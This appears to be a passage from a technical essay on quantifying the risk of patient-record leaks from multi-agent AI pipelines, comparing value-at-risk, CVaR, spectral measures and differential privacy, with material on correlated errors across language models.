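Knowing that losses are only weakly correlated does not rule out a large combined loss. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 borrowers who each have a 1% chance of default, with correlations below 0.1. The worst-case value at risk (VaR) at α = 0.1% is 50 times the VaR estimated by someone who has not yet seen a once-in-a-thousand-years event.

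A rare common cause can explain such a gap. If all 1,000 borrowers default together in just over 0.1% of years and otherwise default independently, the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is still just under 0.1. But VaR is 1,000 defaults, compared with about 20 for ordinary years alone. For 1,000 agents built on one base model, the common cause could be a faulty update to that model, which no test before the update would reveal.

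### Errors that pass from one agent to the next

Agents can fail together because they share a base model, they receive the same difficult request, or one agent's mistake causes another's. The third cause can break the approver's CVaR bound because it changes how often the later agent fails.

Suppose the writing agent leaks 100 records in 1% of runs when the approver tests it on clean passages. Its CVaR at 5% is then 20. With 80 for the retrieval agent, the approver expects a combined CVaR of at most 100. But when the passages already contain other patients' files, the writer leaks half the time. Retrieval returns such passages in 4% of runs, so in the pipeline the writer leaks in

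0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 50% = 2.96%

of runs. Its CVaR is 59 and the pipeline's is 139. Subadditivity still holds, since 80 + 59 = 139, but the approver added a figure from the wrong test. The writer needs testing on the output of the retrieval agents it will work with, including their bad output.

The 90% overlap in failures that Bhardwaj and colleagues found probably had causes besides the handover from one agent to the next. Using a different model for one of the agents weakened the link between their failures, which suggests that some failures came from weaknesses shared by instances of the same model.

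### Backups and correlated errors

Shared failures do the most damage when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. The clinic's pipeline is a series system, in which one faulty agent is enough to cause harm. If the clinic instead puts two filters before the outgoing letters, so that a leak gets out only if both miss it, the filters form a redundant system. Suppose each component fails in a share p of cases and the correlation between their failures is ρ. Both then fail with probability

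p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

For p = 4%, this gives:

| Correlation | Series system: at least one fails | Redundant system: both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.84% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 7.46% | 0.54% |
| 0.25 | 6.88% | 1.12% |
| 0.5 | 5.92% | 2.08% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |

A correlation of 0.25 makes the series system slightly safer, but it makes a failure of both filters seven times as likely. Assuming independence overestimated the risk in Shabadi and Alur's experiment with correlated maximum losses, but it underestimates the risk when one filter is a backup for the other. If the clinic allows both filters to fail in at most 1% of cases, the correlation must stay below about 0.22. At a correlation of 1, the second filter adds no protection because it fails whenever the first does.

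Using models from different companies may not reduce the correlation much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
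|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on HELM. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A clinic that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

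The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. The comparison also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both fail, which determines how much a backup helps. The study's results are more relevant to systems that treat agreement between models as a sign of correctness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes.

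They also simulated a job market, in which an applicant's many applications serve as backups for each other. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings of 20 firms were independent, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections were not errors, since good recruiters would also agree on rejecting unsuitable applicants.

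*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even stronger correlations in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probabilities of 568 events with yes-or-no outcomes, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). This measure raises the correlation because a surprising event gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. Three people who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. The study therefore can't show how much of the correlation comes from similar training. The cause matters less when one model is meant to back up another, because the backup fails on any case that surprises both.

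If two filters failed equally often, and their failures overlapped as much as those of the agents in Bhardwaj and colleagues' missions, the second would prevent only about 5% of the first one's failures. The clinic could make one filter an ordinary program that compares the patient numbers in a letter with the number in the doctor's request. This program would share no training data with the language model, but both filters could still let the letter through if the doctor typed the wrong number.

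## The objection that value-at-risk ignores how severe the tail is

Pipeline B exposes nothing in 99.2% of runs, so its VaR at α = 1% is 0. Its VaR would still be 0 if the list it attaches grew from 1,000 patients to all 50,000 in the database, although its mean loss would rise from 8 records to 400 and its CVaR from 800 to 40,000. Pipeline C's VaR is also 0 whether its fault releases 2,000 records or 50,000.

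This follows from the definition of VaR. Let v be the VaR of a loss distribution, and replace every loss above v with a larger one. This doesn't change the probability of a loss at or below v, or at or below any smaller threshold, so the VaR is still v, however large the new losses are.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall* that VaR is the smallest loss in the worst α share of cases. They think it more natural to ask for the expected loss in those cases, which is CVaR.

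The objection does not apply when the shape of the tail is known. If the losses of several systems are normally distributed with the same mean, VaR, CVaR and the standard deviation all rank the systems in the same order, because the VaR threshold then determines the rest of the tail. Losses from leaked patient records have no such fixed shape, so the objection applies to them.

### How a VaR target can make leaks worse

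The problem is more serious when someone tries to lower VaR rather than only report it. Replacing pipeline A with pipeline B lowers VaR from 10 to 0, but raises the mean loss from 0.3 to 8 and CVaR from 10 to 800. If the two were paths in an agent graph, BucketedVaR would select B because it minimises only VaR.

A vendor could lower pipeline A's VaR without reducing the average number of records it leaks. If the pipeline leaked 40 records in 0.75% of runs instead of 10 records in 3%, the mean would stay at 0.3 and VaR would fall to 0, but CVaR would rise from 10 to 30.

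This can also happen without bad faith. Suppose that for every 10,000 requests, staff have 200 minutes to check some by hand before the pipeline runs. Of those requests, 200 would expose 10 records each and take one minute each to check, and another 100 would expose 1,000 records each and take ten minutes each.

| Use of the 200 minutes | Records still exposed | VaR at 1% | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
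| Check all 200 small requests | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check 20 of the large requests | 82,000 | 10 | 802 |

To meet a VaR target, the staff would check the small requests, which keeps 2,000 records private instead of 20,000. If they were checking the large requests before the clinic set the target, switching would expose another 18,000 records.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, proved a similar result for investment managers. Their manager trades stocks and a bond to maximise expected utility, but must keep the probability of finishing below a set level of wealth at or below α. The manager can insure against any state of the economy, and insurance costs most in the worst states. Since the limit depends on the probability of a shortfall and not its size, the cheapest way to comply is to insure against moderate losses and leave the worst states, with a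 total probability of exactly α, uninsured. The manager pays for part of this insurance by giving up wealth in those worst states, so losses there are larger than they would be without the limit.

In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, a manager with a VaR limit lost only 1% to 10% more in the worst states than a manager with no limit. The difference was much greater when the VaR manager was compared with one whose limit applied to the expected size of shortfalls below the floor. Across 81 combinations of risk aversion, time horizon and limits, the VaR manager's losses in the worst states were at least twice as large in about half the cases, and 16 times as large in the most extreme case. With a cautious manager and a short horizon, the two rules gave almost the same losses.

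The result also depends on how markets behave. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the problem eases when prices can jump, because the manager moves towards insuring against every shortfall. Basak and Shapiro predicted that VaR managers make falling markets more volatile, but Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, found that they tend to reduce market volatility. This disagreement doesn't matter for the clinic, because its decisions don't move any market.

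The manager's incentive carries over to AI systems if the worst failures are the hardest to prevent, which is not always the case. For example, a cap on how many records a query can return is easy to add and stops the largest leaks first.

### Minimising CVaR

CVaR is the most common remedy, partly because it is easy to optimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that

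CVaR_α(L) = min over c of { c + (1/α) · E[max(L − c, 0)] }

Here c is a trial threshold, and max(L − c, 0) is the part of the loss L that exceeds c. The smallest c that achieves the minimum is the VaR, so one minimization gives both measures.

Raising c by one record increases the first term by 1 and reduces the second by about P(L > c)/α. This lowers the sum as long as losses exceed c in more than a share α of runs, so the sum is smallest when c equals the VaR. At that point, the sum is the VaR plus the average excess over it in the worst α share of runs, which is the CVaR.

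At α = 1%, the expression in braces has these values:

| c | Pipeline A | Pipeline B | Pipeline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 800 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 801 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 802 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 804 | 40 |

For pipeline A, the minimum is 10, at c = 10. For B and C, the minima are 800 and 20, both at c = 0. The minima are the CVaRs from the original comparison of the pipelines, and the values of c are the VaRs. Rockafellar and Uryasev's proof assumes continuous losses, but their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to discrete losses like these.

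The formula is unnecessary for choosing among four finished pipelines. It helps when an engineer can adjust a system continuously, because the engineer can then minimise over the system's settings and c at the same time. With N test runs, the expectation becomes an ordinary average:

c + (1/(αN)) · Σ max(ℓᵢ − c, 0)

In finance, where a portfolio's loss is a weighted sum of the losses on its assets, minimising this formula is a linear programme, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. VaR can have many local minima in the same problem. A neural network's loss isn't a convex function of its parameters, so training on this formula isn't guaranteed to find the best network. Training is also wasteful, because at α = 1% about 99 runs in 100 fall below the threshold and contribute nothing to the update of the network's parameters.

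A limit on CVaR is also a limit on VaR, because VaR never exceeds CVaR. The reverse isn't true, as pipeline B shows.

### Spectral measures and entropic value-at-risk

CVaR has a milder version of the flaw it is meant to fix. Pipeline C releases 2,000 records once in 10,000 runs. A pipeline that releases all 50,000 records once in 250,000 runs has the same mean of 0.2 and the same CVaR of 20 at α = 1%. CVaR averages over the worst 1% of runs, so it doesn't change if a leak becomes 25 times as large and 25 times as rare.

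Spectral risk measures can give the worst of these runs extra weight. They have the form

ρ(L) = ∫₀¹ φ(γ) · VaR_γ(L) dγ

where the weight φ is never negative, integrates to 1 and never rises as γ increases. Small values of γ correspond to the worst outcomes, so a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. CVaR is the special case in which φ equals 1/α up to α and 0 beyond it. VaR isn't a spectral measure, because it puts all its weight on one point of the distribution and none on anything worse.

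One simple choice is φ(γ) = a · γ^(a−1), with a between 0 and 1. If a pipeline exposes ℓ records with probability p and none otherwise, the measure equals ℓ · p^a. This is close to the mean when a is near 1 and close to the maximum when a is near 0.

Entropic value-at-risk starts from a standard bound on the tail. For any t > 0,

P(L ≥ x) ≤ E[e^(tL)] / e^(tx)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α, solving for x and taking the lowest result over all t gives

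EVaR_α(L) = inf over t > 0 of (1/t) · ln( E[e^(tL)] / α )

This is never lower than CVaR at the same α. The exponential makes very large losses dominate, as the last column shows.

| Pipeline | CVaR at 1% | Spectral, a = 0.8 | Spectral, a = 0.5 | Entropic VaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 10 |
| B | 800 | 21 | 89 | 977 |
| C | 20 | 1.3 | 20 | 1,148 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole database, once in 250,000 runs | 20 | 2.4 | 100 | about 21,300 |

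Both spectral measures give C a different score from the pipeline that can release the whole database. With a = 0.8, pipeline A ranks first, a ranking that CVaR doesn't give at any α. But the clinic must now choose an entire weighting function instead of one number, and few people have intuitions about whether a should be 0.8 or 0.5.

Entropic VaR is harder to recommend to the clinic. It ranks C as worse than B, although B exposes 40 times as many records on average, and it is close enough to the maximum loss to share most of its problems. It is also infinite whenever the tail is heavier than exponential, even if CVaR is finite.

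### Why the Basel Committee changed its measure

Bank regulators eventually accepted the severity objection. Under the Basel II rules, a bank held capital against trading losses equal to at least three times its average 99% VaR over the previous 60 days, or its latest VaR if that was higher. In 2013 the Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall at 97.5%, and adopted the change in 2016. Kou and Peng quote the Committee's reason, which was that expected shortfall considers both the size and the likelihood of losses beyond the threshold.

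Replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall changes the figure little when tails are thin. For a normal distribution, 99% VaR lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and 97.5% expected shortfall lies 2.34 above it. The gap is wider with heavier tails in Kou and Peng's estimates for a $1 million portfolio of US shares. Under a normal model, VaR is $20,483 and expected shortfall is $20,586. Under a model with heavier tails, they are $22,011 and $22,690.

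The change would make far more difference to the clinic, because Pipeline B has a VaR of 0 at α = 1% and a CVaR of 320 at α = 2.5%. A safety multiplier of three, like the one in Basel II, would not have helped because it would leave a VaR of 0 unchanged.

The VaR threshold also matters to banks in a way that it doesn't for most AI harms. Banks use VaR to set how much capital they hold, and a bank fails if its losses exceed that capital. The clinic has no comparable buffer, because money can compensate patients for a leak but can't make their records private again. A leak just above the threshold is therefore about as bad as one just below it, unless the clinic has a reason to care about a particular number, such as a breach size at which its directors will switch the system off.

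### Median shortfall and limits at several levels

Kou and Peng think the committee chose the wrong replacement. They prefer median shortfall, which is the median loss in the worst α share of cases instead of the mean. It equals VaR at half the risk level:

MS_α(L) = VaR_(α/2)(L)

At α = 1%, the median shortfall is 10 for pipeline A, 1,000 for B, 0 for C and 1 for D. B's median shortfall is higher than its CVaR of 800, so the median isn't always the more lenient measure.

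However, median shortfall is itself a VaR with a higher threshold, so losses beyond it can still grow without limit, and pipeline C still looks perfect. B would look perfect too if it leaked in 0.5% of runs instead of 0.8%.

Kou and Peng reply that expected shortfall can also miss a huge loss. They construct a series of distributions in which the largest loss grows without limit while expected shortfall stays constant. But the loss in their example becomes rarer as it grows, like the release of the whole database once in 250,000 runs. If C's breach grew from 2,000 records to 50,000 and stayed just as frequent, expected shortfall would rise from 20 to 500, while median shortfall would remain at 0. Expected shortfall therefore measures severity better here, though imperfectly.

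A more promising way to use quantiles is to set limits at several levels. A regulator could require at most 10 exposed records in 99% of runs, at most 100 in 99.9% and at most 1,000 in 99.99%. Pipeline B fails the limit at 99.9%. Pipeline C just passes, because its breaches occur in exactly 0.01% of runs, so the regulator would also need to restrict what lies beyond the last level. Suppose the database allows no run to return more than 2,000 records. CVaR at 1% can then be at most

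(0.9% × 100 + 0.09% × 1,000 + 0.01% × 2,000) / 1% = 200

Without that cap, the last 0.01% of runs could each expose all 50,000 records, and the bound would be 680. The combination gives a regulator some control over severity using only limits that are easy to state.

### Outliers and model error

VaR is stable because it barely depends on the size of the most extreme losses, which is also why it gives little information about severity. Suppose a test of pipeline A has 10,000 runs, and in one of them an automatic judge reports a leak of all 50,000 records. VaR at 1% stays at 10, while CVaR jumps from 10 to about 510.

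This stability is helpful if the judge made a mistake, but dangerous if its score was correct. Emmer and colleagues argue that very large values in finance and insurance are usually real, and that insurers may record large claims more accurately than small ones. The same is true of counts of exposed records, which the clinic can check against the database log. Scores from a language-model judge are less trustworthy, so the robustness argument is stronger for them than for bank losses. Even then, someone at the clinic can read the 100 traces in the worst 1% before calculating CVaR, which seems better than adopting a measure that would be the same whether or not the leak happened.

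Kou and Peng also tested how much the estimates depend on the choice of model. They fitted two models to daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1980 to 2012, one with normal tails and one with heavier tails, and compared their estimates for a $1 million portfolio.

| Confidence level | Change in expected shortfall | Change in median shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | $1,743 | $798 |
| 99% | $4,317 | $3,070 |
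| 99.5% | $6,454 | $4,996 |

Expected shortfall changes more than value-at-risk at every level, although the relative gap shrinks further into the tail. This sensitivity matters for regulation because two inspectors who make different but reasonable assumptions should not reach very different verdicts. But a measure of severity should respond when the assumed tail becomes heavier, and a stable figure can give false reassurance if nobody knows how heavy the tail is.

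AI developers also depend less on such models than banks do, because they can run the system thousands of times and observe its losses directly, at least for failures common enough to appear in the test.

### Elicitability and backtesting

Another defence of VaR concerns how to tell a good estimate from a bad one. A risk measure is elicitable if there is a penalty S(x, ℓ), for forecasting x when the loss turns out to be ℓ, whose expected value is lowest when x is the true value of the measure. An auditor can then compare two forecasters by their average penalties. For the mean, the squared error (x − ℓ)² works. For VaR, the penalty is

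α · (x − ℓ) if ℓ ≤ x, and (1 − α) · (ℓ − x) if ℓ > x

At α = 1%, forecasting 0 for pipeline B has an expected penalty of 0.008 × 0.99 × 1,000 = 7.92. Forecasting 1,000 has an expected penalty of 0.992 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.92. The true VaR, 0, has the lower expected penalty, as it should.

No such penalty exists for CVaR. If one forecast is best for each of two pipelines, it must also be best when the clinic sends each request to one of them at random, because the expected penalty is then an average of the two pipelines' expected penalties. CVaR violates this condition. Pipeline D has a CVaR of 1 at α = 1%, and so does a pipeline that exposes 100 records in 0.01% of runs, but if half the requests go to each, CVaR is about 1.5.

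Kou and Peng proved more generally that only the mean and VaR are elicitable among measures that reweight probabilities by the rank of the outcome. This family includes all the spectral measures.

Emmer and colleagues suggest getting around this by forecasting VaR first and then treating CVaR as the mean of the losses beyond it, since both steps have a suitable penalty. Other researchers have found penalties that score VaR and CVaR as a pair. Kou and Peng object that such a penalty can favour a bank that understates CVaR by as much as 45% over a benchmark that gets it right. Their example is weaker than it sounds because the benchmark understates VaR by the same proportion, so both forecasts are wrong. If both had the right VaR, the penalty would favour the one with the correct CVaR.

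Backtesting means checking past forecasts against the losses that followed. For VaR, this mostly means counting how many losses exceed the forecast. If losses are continuous and a forecast at α = 1% is correct, about 100 of 10,000 independent runs should exceed it, give or take 20. According to Kou and Peng, there was no equally direct test for expected shortfall, only tests of the whole distribution or its tail, and a failure in one of those doesn't show that the expected shortfall itself is wrong.

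Emmer and colleagues approximate CVaR by averaging VaR at α, 0.75α, 0.5α and 0.25α. The auditor backtests each VaR and inspects the most extreme losses by hand. At α = 1%, the average for pipeline B is 750, close to its CVaR of 800. For pipeline C, the average is 0 but the CVaR is 20, so the inspection by hand is essential. The Basel Committee's 2013 proposal used a simpler version, in which banks would set capital by expected shortfall and supervisors would still check it by counting VaR violations at two levels, 97.5% and 99%.

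Most of this matters less for testing AI systems. A bank forecasts a new loss distribution each day but observes only one loss from it, so it needs a way to judge forecasts one observation at a time. The clinic can run the same pipeline 10,000 times and average the worst 100 losses, although CVaR generally needs more runs than VaR for the same precision. After deployment, the clinic would face a problem closer to the bank's if the mix of requests kept changing.

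### Weaknesses of CVaR

The CVaR ranking of two pipelines can reverse when α changes. At α = 1%, CVaR is 10 for pipeline A and 20 for pipeline C, so A is better, but at α = 5% it is 6 for A and 4 for C, so C is better. The ranking switches at α = 2%, and nothing about the clinic makes 1% a more natural choice than 5%.

C leads at 5% because CVaR at that level ranks A, B and C exactly as the mean does. When α is larger than the share of runs that leak anything, the worst α share includes every leak, so CVaR equals the mean divided by α. If failures are rare, CVaR adds no new information about severity unless α is very small. The clinic should calculate CVaR at several risk levels and be suspicious of a choice that depends on one of them.

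A different problem is that very heavy tails can make CVaR infinite, as in Tasche's example. Real databases are finite, which keeps CVaR finite but makes it depend on the size of the database. For example, if the chance of exposing more than x records is 1/x up to that size, CVaR at 1% is about 720 with 50,000 records and about 1,180 with 5 million, while VaR is 100 in both cases.

Kou and Peng give the example of someone who walks down a street and has a tiny chance of being killed by a car. If death counts as an infinite loss, expected shortfall is infinite and the person should never go out. This resembles Harsanyi's complaint about maximin, but the problem is the infinite value, which makes the ordinary mean infinite too. If death has any finite value, both the mean and expected shortfall are finite.

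CVaR also requires a measure of how much worse one loss is than another. VaR depends only on the order of losses, so stretching or compressing the scale never changes which of two pipelines has the lower VaR, but it can change which has the lower CVaR. If harm grows with the square root of the number of records, CVaR at 1% is 3.2 for A and 0.45 for C, and C becomes the better pipeline at the same α. The difficulty is worse when a judge can only label a leak "minor", "moderate" or "severe". The clinic can still require that 99% of runs be no worse than moderate, which is a VaR limit. To calculate CVaR, it would first have to decide how many moderate leaks are as bad as a severe one.

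### Yes-or-no violations

VaR loses nothing on severity when a violation is simply present or absent. An agent either sent a payment without approval or it didn't. If the loss is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0,

VaR_α = 0 if p ≤ α, and 1 if p > α

CVaR_α = min(p/α, 1)

Requiring a VaR of 0 at α = 1% limits p to at most 1%, and requiring a CVaR of at most 0.5 at the same α limits p to at most 0.5%. The clinic might as well state the limit on p directly. It should also compare systems by p, because VaR is 0 for every system that meets the limit.

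This applies only when all violations are equally severe. If the clinic gave every leak a loss of 1, pipeline B would rank ahead of A even under CVaR, with a CVaR of 0.8 for B and 1 for A at α = 1%.

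## Privacy loss as a tail risk

A system can leak private information without exposing any record, and a count of exposed records misses such leaks. Suppose a clinic's website shows how many of its patients have HIV, and the number goes from 12 to 13 on the day a new patient registers. Anyone who knows about the registration can work out her diagnosis. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy that covers such cases. It limits how much evidence a system's output can give for one version of a person's record over another.

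Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* that the US Census Bureau used a form of differential privacy for the 2020 census. They stress that an unwelcome inference isn't always a privacy breach. For example, a cancer study that ran from 1952 to 1972 lets an insurer conclude that a smoker born in 1990 has a higher risk of cancer, but the study can't have violated that smoker's privacy because it never had their data.

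### Privacy loss as a random variable

Write M(D) for the output of a system M on a dataset D, and call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. The output must be partly random, usually because the designer adds noise. If the true dataset is D, the privacy loss of an output o against a neighbour D′ is

L = ln( P(M(D) = o) / P(M(D′) = o) )

An output with privacy loss L multiplies the odds in favour of D over D′ by e^L. A loss of 0 means the output is no evidence either way, and a negative loss means it is evidence for the wrong dataset, D′.

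The simplest example is randomised response. Someone asks an agent whether a patient has HIV, and the agent gives the true answer with probability 73% and the opposite answer with probability 27%. A true answer has a loss of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and a false answer has a loss of about −1.

The clinic can count exposed records from the trace of a run, but it can't read a privacy loss off a trace, because the loss also depends on how likely the same output was under data the clinic doesn't have. There is also a separate loss distribution for each pair of neighbours. Differential privacy requires its limit to hold for every pair, so it is always a worst case over inputs. The variants differ in how they treat chance in the output:

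| Variant | Requirement for every pair of neighbours | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | L ≤ ε for every output | Maximum over outcomes |
| Probabilistic | P(L > ε) ≤ δ | VaR at risk level δ |
| Approximate | E[ max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)) ] ≤ δ | Mean of a penalty |

Probabilistic differential privacy is exactly a VaR limit, since P(L > ε) ≤ δ means the same as VaR_δ(L) ≤ ε. Approximate differential privacy is the standard relaxation of the pure form, and its textbook definition looks different. For every set S of possible outputs,

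P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The two versions are equivalent. The set of outputs that requires the largest δ contains exactly those whose loss L exceeds ε. Each output o in this set adds P(M(D) = o) − e^ε · P(M(D′) = o) to the required δ, and this contribution equals P(M(D) = o) · (1 − e^(ε − L)). The contributions sum to the mean in the table.

### What δ means

In the probabilistic form of differential privacy, δ is the chance that the privacy loss exceeds ε. In the approximate form, δ is the mean of a penalty that applies only when the loss exceeds ε and is never more than 1. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) points out that this makes δ a lower bound on the chance of exceeding ε, and it can be much smaller than that chance. People often read δ as the chance itself, and both *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Rothblum, 2016) and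 *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) describe it this way.

At ε = 1, a 1% chance of each of these losses adds the following to δ:

| Loss | Odds multiplied by | Penalty | Added to δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.632 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.982 | 0.010 |
| Infinite (total disclosure) | Infinity | 1 | 0.010 |

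The probabilistic form treats all four rows alike, as a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. Like any VaR limit, it ignores how severe the tail is. The approximate form counts total disclosure about ten times as heavily as a loss of 1.1. Its penalty never exceeds 1, so δ stays finite even when total disclosure is possible, whereas the CVaR of the privacy loss would be infinite.

But δ is a mean, so it can't separate frequency from severity. A δ of 0.01 can reflect either a 1% chance of total disclosure or a 10.5% chance of a loss of 1.1. Mironov (2017) objects in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that a single pair of ε and δ doesn't show whether a system's privacy degrades gradually, so that a person can always plausibly deny what the output suggests, or whether an attacker occasionally learns the secret with certainty.

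Two weaker readings of δ are correct. It is an upper bound on the chance of an infinite loss. It also limits the chance of exceeding twice ε:

P(L > 2ε) ≤ δ / (1 − e^(−ε))

At ε = 1 the right-hand side is about 1.6δ. The small increase in δ is harmless, but doubling ε matters because the output can then multiply the odds by 7.4 instead of 2.7.

Pipeline B attaches the clinic's appointment list in 0.8% of runs, so by the bound on infinite losses, δ can't be below 0.008 for anyone on the list. This minimum would be the same if B exposed one patient instead of 1,000, because differential privacy protects each person separately. With 50,000 patients and δ = 1/50,000, the clinic could publish one randomly chosen record on every run, or the whole database with probability 1/50,000 on each run. Both methods satisfy approximate differential privacy even at ε = 0, and both expose one record per run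 on average. A clinic that fears large breaches therefore needs a separate limit on the number of records exposed in a single run.

The usual advice for ruling out systems like these is to make δ much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people. According to van Dijk and Nguyen, machine learning typically uses a δ of 1/n or 1/(10n). A δ of 1/n permits a system to publish a randomly chosen record every time it runs.

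Total disclosure can also be an unintended result of an algorithm's design. Dwork and Rothblum describe algorithms that first test whether a dataset is safe to analyse, then run an analysis that protects privacy only for safe datasets. When the test wrongly passes a dataset, nothing limits the privacy loss. A clinic that relies on an agent to check letters before releasing them faces the same kind of tail risk.

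Most systems built for differential privacy can't fail totally. Suppose the clinic adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 to its HIV count. The privacy loss is then also normal, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At ε = 1, δ is 0.7%, but the loss exceeds 1 with probability 4.0%.

### Why a quantile limit fails in a pipeline

A privacy guarantee should hold no matter what later components do with an output, as long as they have no other access to the data. This property is called closure under post-processing. Pure and approximate differential privacy have it, but probabilistic differential privacy doesn't.

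In an example from Kifer and colleagues, an agent answers the HIV question twice by randomised response, with fresh randomness each time. The combined loss is 2 if both answers are true, which happens in 53% of runs, and otherwise it is 0 or −2. If a later component discards the second answer, the loss is 1 whenever the first answer is true, which happens in 73% of runs. Discarding the answer therefore raises the chance of a loss above 0.5 from 53% to 73%, although it can't help an attacker.

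Saeidian and colleagues have an example in which a later component breaks a stated guarantee. In a clinical version of it, a patient has one of four equally likely diagnoses, and a retrieval agent turns the diagnosis into one of four codes with these probabilities:

| Diagnosis | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
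| Epilepsy | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Gout | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The example uses pointwise maximal leakage, which differs slightly from the measure in differential privacy. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output raises the probability of any one secret. Code 1 proves that the patient has gout, which raises the probability from 25% to 100%, a leakage of log 4. Code 2 does the same for epilepsy. Codes 3 and 4 raise the probability of asthma and of diabetes only to 27.8%, a leakage of log 10/9. Since codes 1 and 2 together appear in 10% of runs, the agent meets a limit of log 10/9 with δ = 0.1.

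Now a writing agent uses one wording for codes 1 and 3 and another for codes 2 and 4. The first wording raises the probability of gout from 25% to 30%, and the second does the same for epilepsy. Leakage is now log 6/5 on every run. That is above log 10/9, so the pipeline breaks the limit in 100% of runs instead of 10%.

The letter reveals less than the codes did, so no patient is worse off, but it fails a limit that the codes passed. The limit ignored a total disclosure in 10% of runs, and the writing agent spread that disclosure over all runs, where the limit counts it. An engineer who approved the retrieval agent on this limit could not assume that a pipeline containing it would pass. Approximate differential privacy handles this case better. At ε = log(10/9), the smallest valid δ falls from 0.2 for the codes to about 0.16 for the letter.

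Saeidian and colleagues propose the leakage envelope as a remedy. It is the highest quantile of leakage that any later processing could produce. In the example it is log 4 for every δ up to 0.1. To see why, suppose a later component very occasionally relabels code 3 as code 1 and code 4 as code 2. Codes 1 and 2 then appear in slightly more than 10% of runs, and each still leaks almost log 4. The envelope keeps the intuitive meaning of δ and still holds after post-processing. But log 4 is the most that any system can leak about four equally likely secrets, so a bound of log 4 guarantees nothing. The envelope is also hard to compute in general, and their upper bound on it is informative in this example only when δ is above 35%.

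Kifer and colleagues had made the same repair to differential privacy itself. For the noisy HIV count, the chance of a loss above 1 rises from 4.0% to 9.3% under the worst later processing. Their version has another weakness that matters for agent systems with a router. Two components can each meet the limit at ε = 1.01 and δ = 2% while a system that picks between them by coin toss violates it. Setting limits at every level of δ solves this, but it replaces two numbers with a curve.

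### How privacy losses accumulate

When several components with independent randomness release information about the same person, their privacy losses add. By basic composition, if each of k releases satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε, together they satisfy it with parameter kε. This still holds if each component sees the earlier outputs before it acts, provided that it meets its own limit whatever those outputs are. The clinic's writing agent leaked more in the pipeline than in testing because the test used only clean passages. A limit that held for every input would also have applied to the passages the agent received in the pipeline.

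Basic composition assumes that every release has its largest possible loss, which becomes very unlikely as k grows. Some losses are negative, as when randomised response gives a false answer, and they partly cancel the positive ones. Advanced composition uses this. In Dwork and Rothblum's version, k releases satisfy approximate differential privacy for any chosen δ with a total of

ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε(e^ε − 1)/2

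The second term is a bound on the average total loss, and the first allows for bad luck. With ε = 0.01 per release and δ = one in a million, the two methods give these totals:

| Releases | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.8 |

Both bounds are valid, so the clinic can use the lower one. For 1,000 releases, this reduces the total from 10 to 1.7, and the allowed change in the odds from a factor of 22,000 to a factor of less than 6.

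If each release has its own δ, these add up too, by the same reasoning as the union bound. Over a million runs, a δ of 0.00002 per run adds up to 20, which is useless as a limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the total to 1%, the clinic would need a δ of one in 100 million per run.

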